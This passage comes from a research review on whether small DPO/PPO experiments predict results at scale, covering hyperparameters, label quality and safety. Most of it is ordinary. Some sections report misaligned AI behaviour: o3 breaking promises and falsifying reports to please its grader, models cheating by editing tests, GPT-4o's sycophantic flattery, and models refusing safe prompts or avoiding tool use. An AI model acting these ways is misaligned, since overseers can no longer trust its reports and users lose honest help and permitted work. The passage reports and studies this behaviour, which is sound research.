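| Small model, method A | 60% | 52% |
| Small model, method B | 55% | 51% |
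| Large model, method A | 45% | 62% |
| Large model, method B | 54% | 57% |

A researcher who always uses the higher rate will see A win on the small model and B win on the large one. With the best rate for each model, A wins on both.

Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, measured how much DPO's best settings change across five Qwen3 models, with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. After each model's supervised training, the team ran DPO on about 259,000 preference pairs with different combinations of learning rate and $\beta$. They tried nine combinations on every model and added others where a model seemed to need them. They tested the resulting models on four chat benchmarks scored by a judge model and seven benchmarks with fixed answers.

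On the 4-billion-parameter model, the best and worst settings differed by about 295 points on the Elo scale, which comes from chess. A difference of $d$ points corresponds to a win probability of

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

so the best DPO model would beat the worst in about 84.5% of comparisons. DPO itself gained 176 points over the SFT model, a win probability of 73.3%. If that is the gain from the best setting, the worst one left the model about 120 points below where it started, and it would win only about a third of its comparisons with the SFT model. A study that gave DPO one of these bad settings could easily report that preference learning does harm.

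Settings that worked well on small models tended to work badly on large ones. These are the rank correlations between sizes for the nine shared settings:

| Sizes compared | Chat benchmarks | All eleven benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B with 1.7B | 0.70 | 0.93 |
| 4B, 8B and 14B with one another | 0.48 to 0.82 | -0.02 to 0.67 |
| 0.6B or 1.7B with 4B, 8B or 14B | -0.72 to -0.13 | -0.78 to -0.25 |

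All six correlations between a small model and a larger one are negative on both measures. Tuning DPO at 1.7 billion parameters and then moving to 4 billion would have given worse results than picking a setting at random. Across all eleven benchmarks, the best setting at 1.7 billion parameters was the worst of the nine at 4 billion. The rankings of settings at the larger sizes agree on chat, but across all eleven benchmarks there is almost no agreement between the rankings at 8 and 14 billion parameters.

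Each correlation is imprecise. With nine settings, the 95% interval around 0.70 runs from about 0.1 to 0.9, and Mahadik and colleagues trained each setting only once. The six negative values aren't independent, since they all come from the same five sets of runs. They probably all reflect one shift in the preferred learning rate. The team's estimate of the best rate for chat rises as model size increases from 0.6 to 1.7 billion parameters, then falls through 14 billion. At 4 billion, the best rate they tested for chat was $4 \times 10^{-7}$, below every rate in the shared set.

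These rankings compare settings for one algorithm, so they don't directly show that the ranking of algorithms changes. But they make it hard to attribute Li's inversion to the losses themselves, because Li kept the learning rate and $\beta$ fixed while the model size changed. They are also a reason not to copy settings from the 2023 experiments, as later papers have often done, unless the model and data are the same.

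### When a small model hides a problem

Mahadik and colleagues also asked whether good settings for one preference dataset suit another. They repeated the nine shared settings with UltraFeedback and measured what a developer would lose by keeping the best setting from the first dataset. Their measure, called normalised regret, is

$$\frac{\text{best score} - \text{score obtained}}{\text{best score} - \text{worst score}}$$

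so 0 means that the developer still has the best of the nine settings, and 1 means the worst. The regret was 0 at 0.6 billion parameters, 0.25 at 1.7 billion, 0.67 at 4 billion and 1 at both 8 and 14 billion. On the two largest models, the best setting for one dataset was the worst for the other. An experiment on the smallest model would have suggested that settings transfer perfectly between datasets.

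The length of training changed along with the data. UltraFeedback has 60,000 pairs, enough for 469 training steps, while the first dataset gave about 2,030. Shorter runs may need higher learning rates, so the content of the data might not be the reason. Either way, a developer who moves to a dataset of a different size faces both changes.

The smallest model was also the only one on which the judges disagreed. Two judge models, one from the Qwen family and the other from Google's Gemma family, each ranked the nine settings on the chat benchmarks:

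| Rank correlation | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between the two judges | -0.27 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Among the four chat benchmarks | 0.47 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| Among the seven benchmarks with fixed answers | 0.03 | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.01 | -0.10 |

The team suggest that the answers of a 0.6-billion-parameter model may differ too little for judges to tell them apart. If so, a ranking obtained at that size depends heavily on the choice of judge. High agreement between judges at the other sizes doesn't prove that they are right, because they could share a bias. The benchmarks with fixed answers hardly agree with one another at any size, but this is less of a concern because they measure different abilities, such as mathematics, common sense and truthfulness, and a setting that improves one may harm another.

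Validation loss, the DPO loss on preference pairs held back from training, was a poor guide to benchmark scores, although it has the advantage of needing no judge. Choosing the setting with the lowest validation loss gave an average regret of 0.62 on the chat benchmarks and 0.50 on the others, and at 0.6 billion parameters this method picked the worst setting for chat. The rank correlation between validation loss and benchmark scores, pooled across sizes, was between 0.10 and 0.18. This is partly because $\beta$ appears in the loss, so losses at different values of $\beta$ aren't directly comparable. But even with $\beta$ fixed, the correlation ranged from -0.67 to 0.67. Tang and colleagues had found much the same for classification accuracy.

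A short run on the target model was a better guide than a full run on a smaller one. After about 30% of training, the correlation between the current and final rankings of settings across all eleven benchmarks was 0.85 or slightly higher for the three smallest models, 0.76 for the 8-billion-parameter model and 0.63 for the largest. At 4 billion parameters, the setting that led at that point also finished best.

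People still tune small models because tuning larger ones takes much more compute. Judging from the team's accounts, one DPO run took about 23 GPU-hours at 0.6 billion parameters and about 165 at 14 billion. The whole study, including evaluation, used nearly 12,000 GPU-hours for one algorithm and models no larger than 14 billion parameters. A similar study of ten algorithms on a model thirty times larger would need far more compute than most laboratories have.

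### Two comparisons at 70 billion parameters

Research on larger models includes controlled comparisons, in which one team trains the same model with several methods, and recipes that use only one method. In 2024, NVIDIA published two controlled comparisons with 70-billion-parameter Llama models, both based on human ratings or preferences.

The first, *HelpSteer2* (2024), trained Llama 3 70B on 100,000 conversations with supervised learning, then used either DPO on 7,221 pairs or PPO against a reward model built from the same human ratings. Iterated DPO added another round on pairs that the model generated and the reward model ranked.

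| Llama 3 70B | ArenaHard | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | MT-Bench | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 39.6 | 32.9 | 7.96 | 60.3 |
| DPO | 41.8 | 30.7 | 8.04 | 63.2 |
| Iterated DPO | 42.5 | 29.2 | 8.09 | 63.3 |
| PPO | 39.9 | 33.2 | 8.13 | 56.3 |

No method is best overall. DPO scores higher than PPO on ArenaHard, but their 95% intervals extend more than 2 points either way and overlap. PPO leads on AlpacaEval and MT-Bench. The clearest difference is on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, where PPO fell 4 points below the SFT model and DPO rose 3 points above it. Ivison and colleagues also found PPO 2.5 points behind DPO on truthfulness with a 13-billion-parameter model, so this difference seems to persist at a larger size. The HelpSteer2 team suspects that PPO drifted because its prompts contained few multiple-choice questions.

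Four months later, *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) reported very different results. The team started from Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, which had already been through preference learning, and collected direct human comparisons of answers. They trained the model with PPO, REINFORCE and three forms of DPO. Their version of REINFORCE, with four answers per prompt, is the method Ahmadian and colleagues called RLOO.

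| Llama 3.1 70B | ArenaHard | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | MT-Bench | Average answer length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.7 | 38.1 | 8.22 | 1,729 |
| DPO | 52.8 | 40.4 | 8.66 | 1,502 |
| DPO, scaled by strength of preference | 52.9 | 41.0 | 8.74 | 1,515 |
| PPO | 58.6 | 43.8 | 8.74 | 1,843 |
| RLOO | 85.0 | 57.6 | 8.98 | 2,200 |

RLOO beat DPO by 32 points on ArenaHard and 17 on AlpacaEval. Its answers were 46% longer, which may have helped it on ArenaHard, but its lead is still large on AlpacaEval, which adjusts for length. DPO improved two of the three scores but not ArenaHard, so whether DPO training helped at all depends on the benchmark.

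NVIDIA's comparison is the best evidence that a ranking from the small tests can carry over to a much larger model. Ahmadian and colleagues had ranked RLOO first, PPO second and DPO third on TL;DR with a 6.9-billion-parameter model. NVIDIA found the same order, except that PPO and the scaled form of DPO tied on MT-Bench. The NVIDIA team had followed the earlier paper in setting up RLOO, so developers acted on a small-scale result and got good results. The size of RLOO's lead over DPO did not carry over. It was 11 points on TL;DR and 32 on ArenaHard, though win rates against different baselines are hard to compare.

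The same earlier study's HH results would have been a worse predictor, because they ranked RLOO first but put PPO far behind DPO. Two rankings of three methods also match by chance one time in six, and the first NVIDIA comparison found no clear order between DPO and PPO. Between its two comparisons, the NVIDIA team changed the starting model, the kind of human feedback and the reward model, and gave PPO a second round of training. Those changes altered the gap between DPO and PPO even though the number of parameters stayed the same.

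It is uncertain why RLOO outperformed PPO. RLOO reached higher rewards than PPO from the same reward model, so PPO may have been poorly optimised, as it seems to have been in the 2023 experiments. The team hypothesised that PPO's value model introduced bias and made training less stable, which matches what Ahmadian and colleagues found on small models. DPO had a different disadvantage, since it trained offline on a small dataset.

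Judging was unreliable for Qwen3's smallest model, perhaps because all the answers were similarly poor. It may also be unreliable for the strongest models. RLOO scored 85.0 on ArenaHard, above the 79.3 of GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's best models. *HelpSteer2-Preference* warns that the judge, GPT-4-Turbo, is generally considered weaker than some of the models it scored, so it may have missed real differences in quality.

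The 2024 comparison shaped NVIDIA's next paper in the series. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) trained Llama 3.3 70B with RLOO and cited the 2024 results to justify the choice. It did not run PPO or DPO, so its success is not independent evidence about which method is best. It does show how much scores depend on the reward model. With the algorithm held fixed, ArenaHard rose from 62.4 to 87.0 with a reward model trained on English preferences, to 80.7 with the older reward model and to 69.8 with a multilingual one.

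None of the three papers includes a smaller model trained in the same way, so they show which method did best at 70 billion parameters but not whether the ranking would have been different at 7 billion.

### What Meta reported about its 405-billion-parameter model

Meta's Llama 3 405B is the largest model for which these sources describe a choice between DPO and PPO. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta trained it with DPO after exploring PPO and similar methods. The report states that DPO needed less computing power for large models and performed better, especially on benchmarks of how well a model follows precise instructions.

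This seems to confirm the 2023 finding at nearly seventy times the size of the largest model in the original experiments. But the report describes the choice in a single sentence and gives no scores. It also omits the PPO settings, the size of the models on which Meta compared the methods, and the compute each method received. PPO has often failed because of how it was implemented, so without these details a reader can't tell whether Meta compared DPO with a well-run PPO.

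Meta's DPO was also quite different from the original. Meta trained in six rounds, and in each round people compared answers from the latest models. According to the report, this kept the preference data close to what the policy would generate. This is between offline and online training, and Lanchantin and colleagues later found that DPO with fairly infrequent updates can do as well as fully online DPO. Meta's result is therefore weak evidence for training once on a fixed dataset, as in TL;DR or HH.

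The team also changed the loss to exclude formatting tokens, such as the marker that ends an answer. Both the winning and losing answers contain these tokens, so the loss pushed their probability up and down at the same time, which could make the model repeat itself or stop abruptly. They also added a supervised term on the winning answer, with a weight of 0.2, to keep its probability from falling. Such problems have little opportunity to appear in a summary of a few dozen tokens, whereas Meta's preference data averaged 3.8 turns per conversation and about 284 tokens per answer.

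Meta used a learning rate of $10^{-5}$ and a $\beta$ of 0.1. That learning rate is 25 times the best one for chat on Mahadik and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter model. Extending their downward trend to 405 billion parameters would have given a much lower rate. But the data, the number of updates and the loss were all different, and Mahadik and colleagues warn against using their trend to predict other sizes.

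Mahadik and colleagues note that people generally reuse published recipes, such as those from the open projects Tülu 3 and Olmo 3, in related experiments. These recipes give settings that worked for a particular model and dataset. A recipe is good evidence that a method can produce a useful model. To show that another method would have been worse, developers would need to publish the alternatives they rejected, with scores and tuning details.

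Some results from small models can't carry over to the largest ones because they depend on labels or training data from a larger model. Guo and colleagues' online DPO, for instance, needed a much larger labelling model to get its big lead over offline DPO on TL;DR. A company training its largest model has no larger one to provide labels. Meta ran into a similar limit when it used supervised training to teach programming. Its 8- and 70-billion-parameter models improved significantly when trained on data written by a larger model, but the 405-billion-parameter model did not benefit from training on its own data and sometimes got worse. To get past this, the team ran the generated programs and used the test results and error messages to correct them.

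## Does success on HH dialogue predict safe behaviour?

Real use can differ from a small test in the behaviour that matters as well as in model size. The 2023 dialogue test measured helpfulness but not harmlessness. A developer who relies on such results for safety has to assume that an algorithm with a high win rate on HH also produces models that refuse dangerous requests, tell the truth and behave well when they use tools on their own.

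Several studies show that models with good chat scores can behave unsafely. It is harder to say whether the best algorithm on HH is also the safest, because very few studies train models with several algorithms and then measure both HH performance and safety.

### What the harmlessness labels record

Bai and colleagues deliberately left "harmful" undefined for the crowdworkers who provoked the model and picked the more harmful reply. The dataset records the other reply as preferred. Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, read about 4,200 of these preferred conversations, a random tenth of the total, and sorted them by how the model had replied:

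| Preferred reply in the harmlessness data | Share |
|---|---|
| Acceptable: refuses, or explains why the request is harmful | 11.8% |
| Unhelpful: writes nonsense, repeats the query or fails to understand it | 44.5% |
| Harmful: answers the request, or gives a harmful opinion about a minority | 43.7% |

A single researcher read each conversation, so another team might get somewhat different shares. But so few replies were acceptable that moderate disagreement would not change the conclusion. The crowdworkers' provocations also ranged from questions about violent crimes to one about what the model would write if it were eating alphabet soup, and the dataset gives all of them equal weight.

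Comparisons can't show whether the preferred reply was good. Suppose one pair contains a polite refusal and a mildly rude answer, with hidden scores of 5 and 4, and another contains two sets of instructions for a crime, with scores of -5 and -6. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the higher-scoring reply has a 73% chance of being preferred in both pairs, so the training loss is the same for both. The supervised stage makes this worse, because Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B to imitate the preferred replies, including the harmful ones, before applying DPO. If the audit's shares hold for the whole dataset, about 12% of the replies the model imitates are harmful.

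People also disagree with many of the labels. In *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment*, Yeh, Wang and colleagues (2024) had three annotators relabel 160 HH pairs. The annotators judged the rejected reply better in 25% of the pairs, and their agreement was moderate, at 0.46 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The most common reason for disagreement (37%) was that they set different thresholds for the same criterion. When they agreed that both replies were bad, the usual problems were harmful suggestions in both (39%) or misinformation and irrelevance in both (36%). The original crowdworkers had no "both are bad" option, so they had to pick one.

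*RLTHF* (2025) arrives at a similar figure by a different method. The team trained a reward model on all the human labels and found that it still contradicted 25% of them on HH and 20% on TL;DR. Some of those contradictions must be the reward model's own mistakes. However, when the team reversed the contradicted labels and ran DPO again, the win rate against the SFT model improved, so the reversals probably corrected more labels than they spoiled. Some preferred replies are also factually wrong. *Wait, that's not an option* reports that over 40% were incorrect in a sample of 50 HH questions with answers, though with so few examples the true share could be about 14 points higher or lower. (*Wait, that's not an option* (2024) is mainly about how models handle multiple-choice questions with no correct option.)

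HH isn't unusual in this respect. According to *Diverging Preferences* (2024), annotators disagreed on about 39% of the pairs in another dataset, MultiPref. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found that the typical annotator in a third dataset, PRISM, gave conflicting scores on more than half of the similar prompts they rated. Written definitions may help. The annotators for *Value Imprint* (2024) used a codebook to identify the human values in HH replies, and their agreement reached 0.85 in a trial on 200 preferences. That task may be easier than choosing the better reply, though.

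Random errors in the labels make learning harder for every algorithm, but a consistent pattern in the labels is something an algorithm can learn. If crowdworkers regularly preferred a confused reply to a toxic one, an algorithm that fits their preferences more closely will produce more confused replies.

### What models learn from HH

Chehbouni and colleagues tested this by training three small models with DPO, using the settings from the 2023 experiments. They trained one version of each model on only the helpfulness data and another on all of HH. They then evaluated the models on XSTest, which contains unsafe prompts as well as safe prompts that a model might refuse because of a particular word or topic.

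| | Unsafe prompts refused | Safe prompts refused | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-large, helpfulness data | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.0 |
| GPT-2-large, all of HH | 61.2% | 33.7% | 27.5 |
| Pythia-2.8B, helpfulness data | 1.4% | 0.1% | 1.3 |
| Pythia-2.8B, all of HH | 44.2% | 16.0% | 28.2 |
| OPT-2.7B, helpfulness data | 1.0% | 0.1% | 0.9 |
| OPT-2.7B, all of HH | 62.5% | 26.0% | 36.6 |

Models trained only on the helpfulness data refused almost nothing. Adding the harmlessness data produced many refusals, but a large share of them were for safe prompts. The refusal counts also rely on searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry", so a reply that apologises for not understanding the question may count as a refusal. The word "sorry" appeared in 20% of GPT-2-large's outputs after training on all of HH, and in 0.1% after training on the helpfulness data alone. Many of the preferred replies fail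 to understand the question, so the models are probably imitating that confusion in some of the replies that appear safe.

Refusals also varied with the group mentioned in the prompt. Terms such as "Muslim" and "Jewish" occur more often in the harmlessness data than in the helpfulness data, while "old" and "young" show the opposite pattern. On safe prompts that differed only in the group they mentioned, GPT-2-large refused 92% of those about African Americans and 88% of those about Hispanic people, but 30% of those about young people and 20% of those about older people. The team then removed every conversation whose prompt contained one of 50 identity terms and retrained the models. GPT-2-large refused fewer safe prompts (23.2%) but also fewer unsafe ones (49.2%), so it was hardly better at distinguishing safe prompts from unsafe ones.

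This study compares versions of the data and uses only one algorithm. It uses DPO because the 2023 paper had reported that DPO did best on HH, so a ranking based on helpfulness determined which algorithm was used to study safety.

Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, did use both algorithms. They took three Pythia models and Llama-7B, gave each supervised training on HH, and then trained one copy with PPO and another with DPO. These are the average changes over all four models and both algorithms, relative to the models before any HH training:

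| | Change | Stage with the most effect |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with stereotypes | up 150% | Supervised training |
| Accuracy on TruthfulQA | down 25% | Supervised training |
| Leaks of private information | up 12% | PPO or DPO |
| Failures to recognise immoral acts | down 31% | Both stages |
| Toxic language | little change | Small rise, then small fall |

In the privacy test, a user gives the model some personal information, asks it to keep the information private, and later asks for it. A model that has learned to do what the latest message asks is more likely to reveal it, which would explain the increase in leaks. The toxicity result fits the audit of the labels, in which a toxicity detector flagged 5.7% of the preferred replies and 8.6% of the rejected ones. Supervised training on the preferred replies therefore includes some toxic examples, while training that compares them with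 the rejected replies pushes the model away from toxicity.

The improvement in ethics may be smaller than it seems. To measure stereotyping, Li and colleagues asked the models whether they agreed with 1,152 biased statements and counted the share of "yes" answers. To measure ethics, they described 983 immoral acts, asked whether each was against human morality, and counted the share of "no" answers. A model that says yes more often, whatever the question, will look more biased on the first measure and more ethical on the second. Li and colleagues suggest that HH training makes models more inclined to agree with users, which would explain both results. Including some innocent acts would have shown whether the models had become better at recognising immoral ones.

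The study gives little reason to prefer either algorithm. Failures to recognise immoral acts fell from 56.8% to 38.3% with PPO and 40.3% with DPO, and both models ended with much higher stereotyping scores. Most of the worsening in bias and truthfulness happened during supervised training, which both shared, so switching algorithms would not have prevented it.

### PPO and DPO on harmful requests

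The best comparison of algorithms on chat safety is the SafeRLHF experiment by Xu and colleagues, in which DPO produced far fewer safe answers than PPO. The SafeRLHF dataset labels each answer as safe or unsafe and records which answer in a pair is more helpful and which is safer. The team combined these labels into one preference, choosing the more helpful answer if both were safe and the safer one otherwise. They could then remove particular kinds of pair and see how DPO's results changed. In the table, each DPO row marked "also" keeps the changes from the rows above it.

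| Llama 2 7B | Safe answers | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model, trained on general instructions | 41.6% | -2.6 |
| DPO | 55.4% | -4.2 |
| DPO, after supervised training on safe answers | 71.8% | -1.6 |
| Also without pairs in which both answers are unsafe | 80.8% | +2.5 |
| Also without pairs in which both answers are safe | 95.8% | -2.9 |
| PPO | 99.5% | +1.7 |
| PPO, after supervised training on safe answers | 99.6% | +4.5 |

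Removing pairs in which both answers were unsafe made DPO both safer and more helpful. The audit suggests that HH contains many such pairs, but developers can't easily remove them because HH has no safety labels for individual answers. Also removing pairs in which both answers were safe raised safety by another 15 points but lowered helpfulness by more than 5. Only in those pairs did the preference record helpfulness, so without them DPO could learn only about safety.

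DPO's safety rate therefore varied by 40 points with the starting model and the data, while PPO's hardly moved. Automatic evaluation models scored both safety and helpfulness, and people might have judged some answers differently. But scoring errors are unlikely to explain a difference as large as 55.4% versus 99.5%.

Xu and colleagues also trained Llama 2 7B on HH with the same methods, so their study comes closest here to testing whether the methods' ranking on HH predicts their ranking on safety. For SafeRLHF, the DPO row below shows results for the version with all the filtering applied.

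| Llama 2 7B | HH, reward score | HH, wins against the preferred reply | SafeRLHF, safe answers | SafeRLHF, helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.611 | 55% | 95.8% | -2.9 |
| Iterated DPO | 0.678 | 55% | 99.9% | -3.0 |
| PPO | 0.718 | 57% | 99.5% | +1.7 |

Ordinary DPO ranks last on both HH reward score and safety rate. PPO ranks above iterated DPO on reward but below it on safety, where they differ by only 0.4 points. With Llama 1, iterated DPO again had the highest safety rate (100.0%), followed by PPO (98.6%) and DPO (93.1%). This is modest evidence that an HH ranking can carry over to safety in chat when researchers train on suitable safety data.

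The sizes of the differences didn't carry over. GPT-4's win rates on HH are nearly the same for all three methods, yet even the filtered DPO model gave about eight times as many unsafe answers as the PPO model (4.2% against 0.5%). The HH win rates also didn't predict that PPO would be so much more helpful on SafeRLHF. In Ahmadian and colleagues' HH results, DPO beat PPO by 10 to 30 points, so a developer who used those results would have expected DPO to do better.

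### How training on refusals can reduce them

DPO can make a model less safe even when the preference labels favour safety. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) showed this with Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already refused most unsafe requests. Each model generated two answers to every unsafe prompt in the SORRY-Bench collection. A judge model classified each answer as a refusal or not, and the preference label went to the refusal if only one answer was a refusal. If both answers were of the same kind, a reward model chose between them.

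The team then trained each model on its own pairs with DPO. On the training prompts, Gemma's refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8% and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%. The drops on held-out prompts were similar. This training did not reward helpfulness, so the usual trade-off between safety and helpfulness can't explain the result.

DPO's loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios, so it can fall while both answers become less likely, as long as the loser's probability falls faster. Razin and colleagues call a fall in the winner's probability "likelihood displacement". When both answers become less likely, other answers must become more likely, and these may be worse than either answer in the pair.

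The team trained models on a single prompt with one-word answers to find out which answers gain probability. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to a low of 0.01, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the words that gained the most.

The explanation lies in how a language model scores words. It computes an internal state $h$ from the text so far and compares it with a vector $W_z$ for each possible next word $z$. Training on a pair moves the state in the direction $W_{y_w} - W_{y_l}$. Apart from a term that is the same for all other words, the log-probability of another word $z$ therefore changes in proportion to

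$$W_z \cdot \big(W_{y_w} - W_{y_l}\big)$$

If the winner and the loser mean nearly the same thing, the subtraction removes most of their shared meaning. The remainder can point towards words with quite different meanings.

In an invented example, each word's vector is a single number that measures how negative the word is: 1 for "No", 1.5 for "Never" and -1 for "Yes". The winner minus the loser is -0.5, so training moves the state in the negative direction, which favours "Yes". If the word vectors stay fixed and the state moves by -2, the probabilities change as follows:

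| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| "No" (winner) | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| "Never" (loser) | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| "Yes" | 0.10 | 0.88 |

The model was twice as likely to answer "No" as "Never" before training and more than five times as likely after it, so the DPO loss fell. But the trained model answers "Yes" most of the time. The refusal experiment had the same structure, because the model had written two refusals for more than 70% of the prompts.

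For longer answers, Razin and colleagues measure similarity by adding up the model's internal states over each answer. With $H_w$ and $H_l$ as the sums for the winner and the loser, the score is

$$H_w \cdot H_l - \lVert H_w \rVert^2$$

A high score means that the model represents the two answers similarly. The team trained separately on groups of 512 UltraFeedback pairs that differed in score. The probability of the preferred answers fell more in groups with higher scores and rose in the group with the lowest. The difference in wording between the two answers did not predict the fall.

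In the refusal experiment, training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores prevented the drop and made the models refuse more often than before. Adding a supervised term on the winning answer, as Meta had done for Llama 3, also prevented the drop but raised the refusal rate less.

This complicates the advice to train offline methods on answers close to what the policy would write. In Razin and colleagues' pairs, the two answers were too much alike. Poor coverage was not the obvious problem, because the models had written the answers themselves. DPO did not reduce refusals when applied to SORRY-Bench's own answers, which various models had written and people had labelled.

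The study's theory applies to losses that depend only on the gap between the two answers, including IPO and SLiC. The study didn't test PPO or use HH data. PPO should have some protection, since it samples answers during training and would lower the probability of a harmful one if the reward model scored it badly. A comparison based only on helpfulness could easily miss the failure, or even reward it, because a model that stops refusing gives users more of the help they ask for.

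### An update that users liked

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and made it noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company began withdrawing the update within days.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks before the release. Tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality generally looked good. A small share of real users tried the new model and seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, and no release test measured sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results.

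The trial with users was in many ways a better version of an HH comparison. Real users judged the model on their own questions, which ruled out an unrepresentative dataset or an automatic judge as the cause of any failure. The trial still didn't detect the problem, because the model was flattering the users who judged it. Making a preference test more realistic doesn't help if people prefer the harmful behaviour.

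OpenAI initially explained the problem as the combined effect of several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably weakened the main reward that had limited sycophancy. A small experiment that varies one component at a time would not detect an effect that appears only when several changes combine. OpenAI's account shows that a model can get good chat results, even from real users, and still behave in ways its developer considers unsafe, but it doesn't compare algorithms.

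### Models that learn what the grader wants

A user can notice flattery by reading a few replies. A model that behaves well only because it expects a reward is harder to detect, since its behaviour looks right whenever the grader (any automatic process that scores a model's output) rewards the right thing. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested for this by changing what a model believes about its grader and checking whether its behaviour changes to match.

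The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points of one reinforcement-learning run. The run aimed to improve the model's capabilities and included no safety training, so the evidence concerns rewards other than human preference. The procedure had four steps:

1. They generated thousands of documents, such as news articles and internal memos, which stated that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty.
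2. They generated a matching set with the two preferences swapped.
3. They trained one copy of the model on each set.
4. They gave both copies a coding task in which the model had to promise not to use a certain tool and could finish only by breaking the promise.

A model that cares only about what its developers want should break the promise less often when the documents say that the leadership wants honesty. The late version of o3 did the opposite:

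| Share of runs in which the model broke its promise | Early in training | Late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | 40% | 87% |
| Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | 24% | 9% |
| Difference | 16 points | 78 points |

On a second task, which tempted the model to falsify a report, the difference was again small for the early version and large for the late one. A broader test used harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the later versions followed the grader's supposed preference more closely, while their behaviour changed much less in conflicts that didn't involve the grader. The trend was clear on some evaluations and mixed on others.

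The paper cautions that all this comes from a single training run and mostly from short tasks. The study had no comparison model trained with a different algorithm, so it can't show whether DPO, or PPO on human preferences, would produce less reward-seeking. The same kind of training can also have very different effects on different models. Redwood Research, a safety organisation, had trained two open models with reinforcement learning on programming tasks until they cheated by editing the tests. On one coding-style choice, the average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 points in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5.

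These results matter for HH because a chat score may not reveal the tendency at all. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model might try to satisfy the user in ordinary conversation but reason about graders on tasks that resemble its reinforcement-learning environments. They also cite Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2025), which found that rewarding a model for unintended behaviour can lead to misconduct well outside the tasks it trained on. Researchers can partly prevent this by narrowing the gap between what they intend and what they reward. That remedy concerns the instructions and the reward, so it doesn't help a developer choose between algorithms either.

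### From chat to agents

An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a program that runs code. Safe chat replies are weak evidence that an agent will behave safely, because it can do harm through its actions while its words remain polite. *ClawSafety* (2026) reports that Plaut (2026) found that safety training survives later training for helpfulness in agents, but that the trade-off between safety and helpfulness works differently in agents than in chat.

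Agent tests can mislead in the same way as chat tests. *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (2026) evaluated Qwen3-4B after supervised training with AgentAlign, a method for making agents safer. The model's score fell from 64% to 17% on a demanding test of tool use over several turns, and from 86% to 65% on a second test. The scores fell because the model had learned to refuse or avoid using tools. The original AgentAlign paper had reported almost no loss of usefulness, but it measured this on the harmless tasks in a safety benchmark. The loss appeared only in the newer tests, which required the right sequence of tool calls. The study covers only supervised training, so it doesn't rank algorithms.

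No published study appears to rank the same algorithms on both HH dialogue and agent safety, but recent work covers parts of the question. *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (2026) compares DPO, GRPO and several supervised methods on harmful requests and reasoning problems, without tool use. *SafeEvolve* (2026) includes supervised training, DPO and GRPO as baselines for tool-using agents. *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026) compares supervised training, reinforcement learning and a combination of the two on six agent benchmarks, and recommends the combination.

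The baselines in *SafeEvolve* also use different training data and feedback from HH. DPO trains on pairs of whole action sequences that the starting model produced in the tool-use environment, and GRPO's reward comes from an automatic check of safety and usefulness. If DPO ranked differently there than on HH, the reason could be the data, the source of feedback or the move from chat to tools.

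## How can a small experiment be made to predict a large one?

Many of the reversals so far have causes that a researcher can control, such as too few prompts, a single training run, settings copied from another model, or a comparison at only one amount of training. Removing these causes doesn't guarantee that a ranking from a small experiment will hold in a large one, but it makes a reversal much easier to interpret.

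### How many prompts, and how many training runs

Spangher and colleagues' 200 prompts could usually tell a win rate of 60% from an even split, but telling two good methods apart takes far more. If each method faces its own random sample of prompts, the number needed per method is

$$n = (1.96 + 0.84)^2\;\frac{p_A(1-p_A) + p_B(1-p_B)}{(p_A - p_B)^2}$$

The 1.96 is for the usual 95% threshold and the 0.84 is for 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting a real gap. For win rates of 62% and 66%, this gives $7.85 \times 0.46 / 0.0016$, or about 2,250 prompts per method. Because the formula divides by the square of the gap, halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of prompts needed.

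The same prompts can serve both methods, which makes the test cheaper. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends analysing the difference between two models prompt by prompt. Some prompts are easy for every model and others hard for every model, and this shared variation cancels when one subtracts one score from the other. If the two methods' scores have a correlation of $\rho$ across prompts, the numerator of the formula falls by $2\rho\sqrt{p_A(1-p_A)\,p_B(1-p_B)}$. A correlation of 0.5 cuts the required number by half:

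| True win rates | Separate prompts, per method | Shared prompts, correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 62% and 72% | 340 | 170 |
| 62% and 66% | 2,250 | 1,130 |
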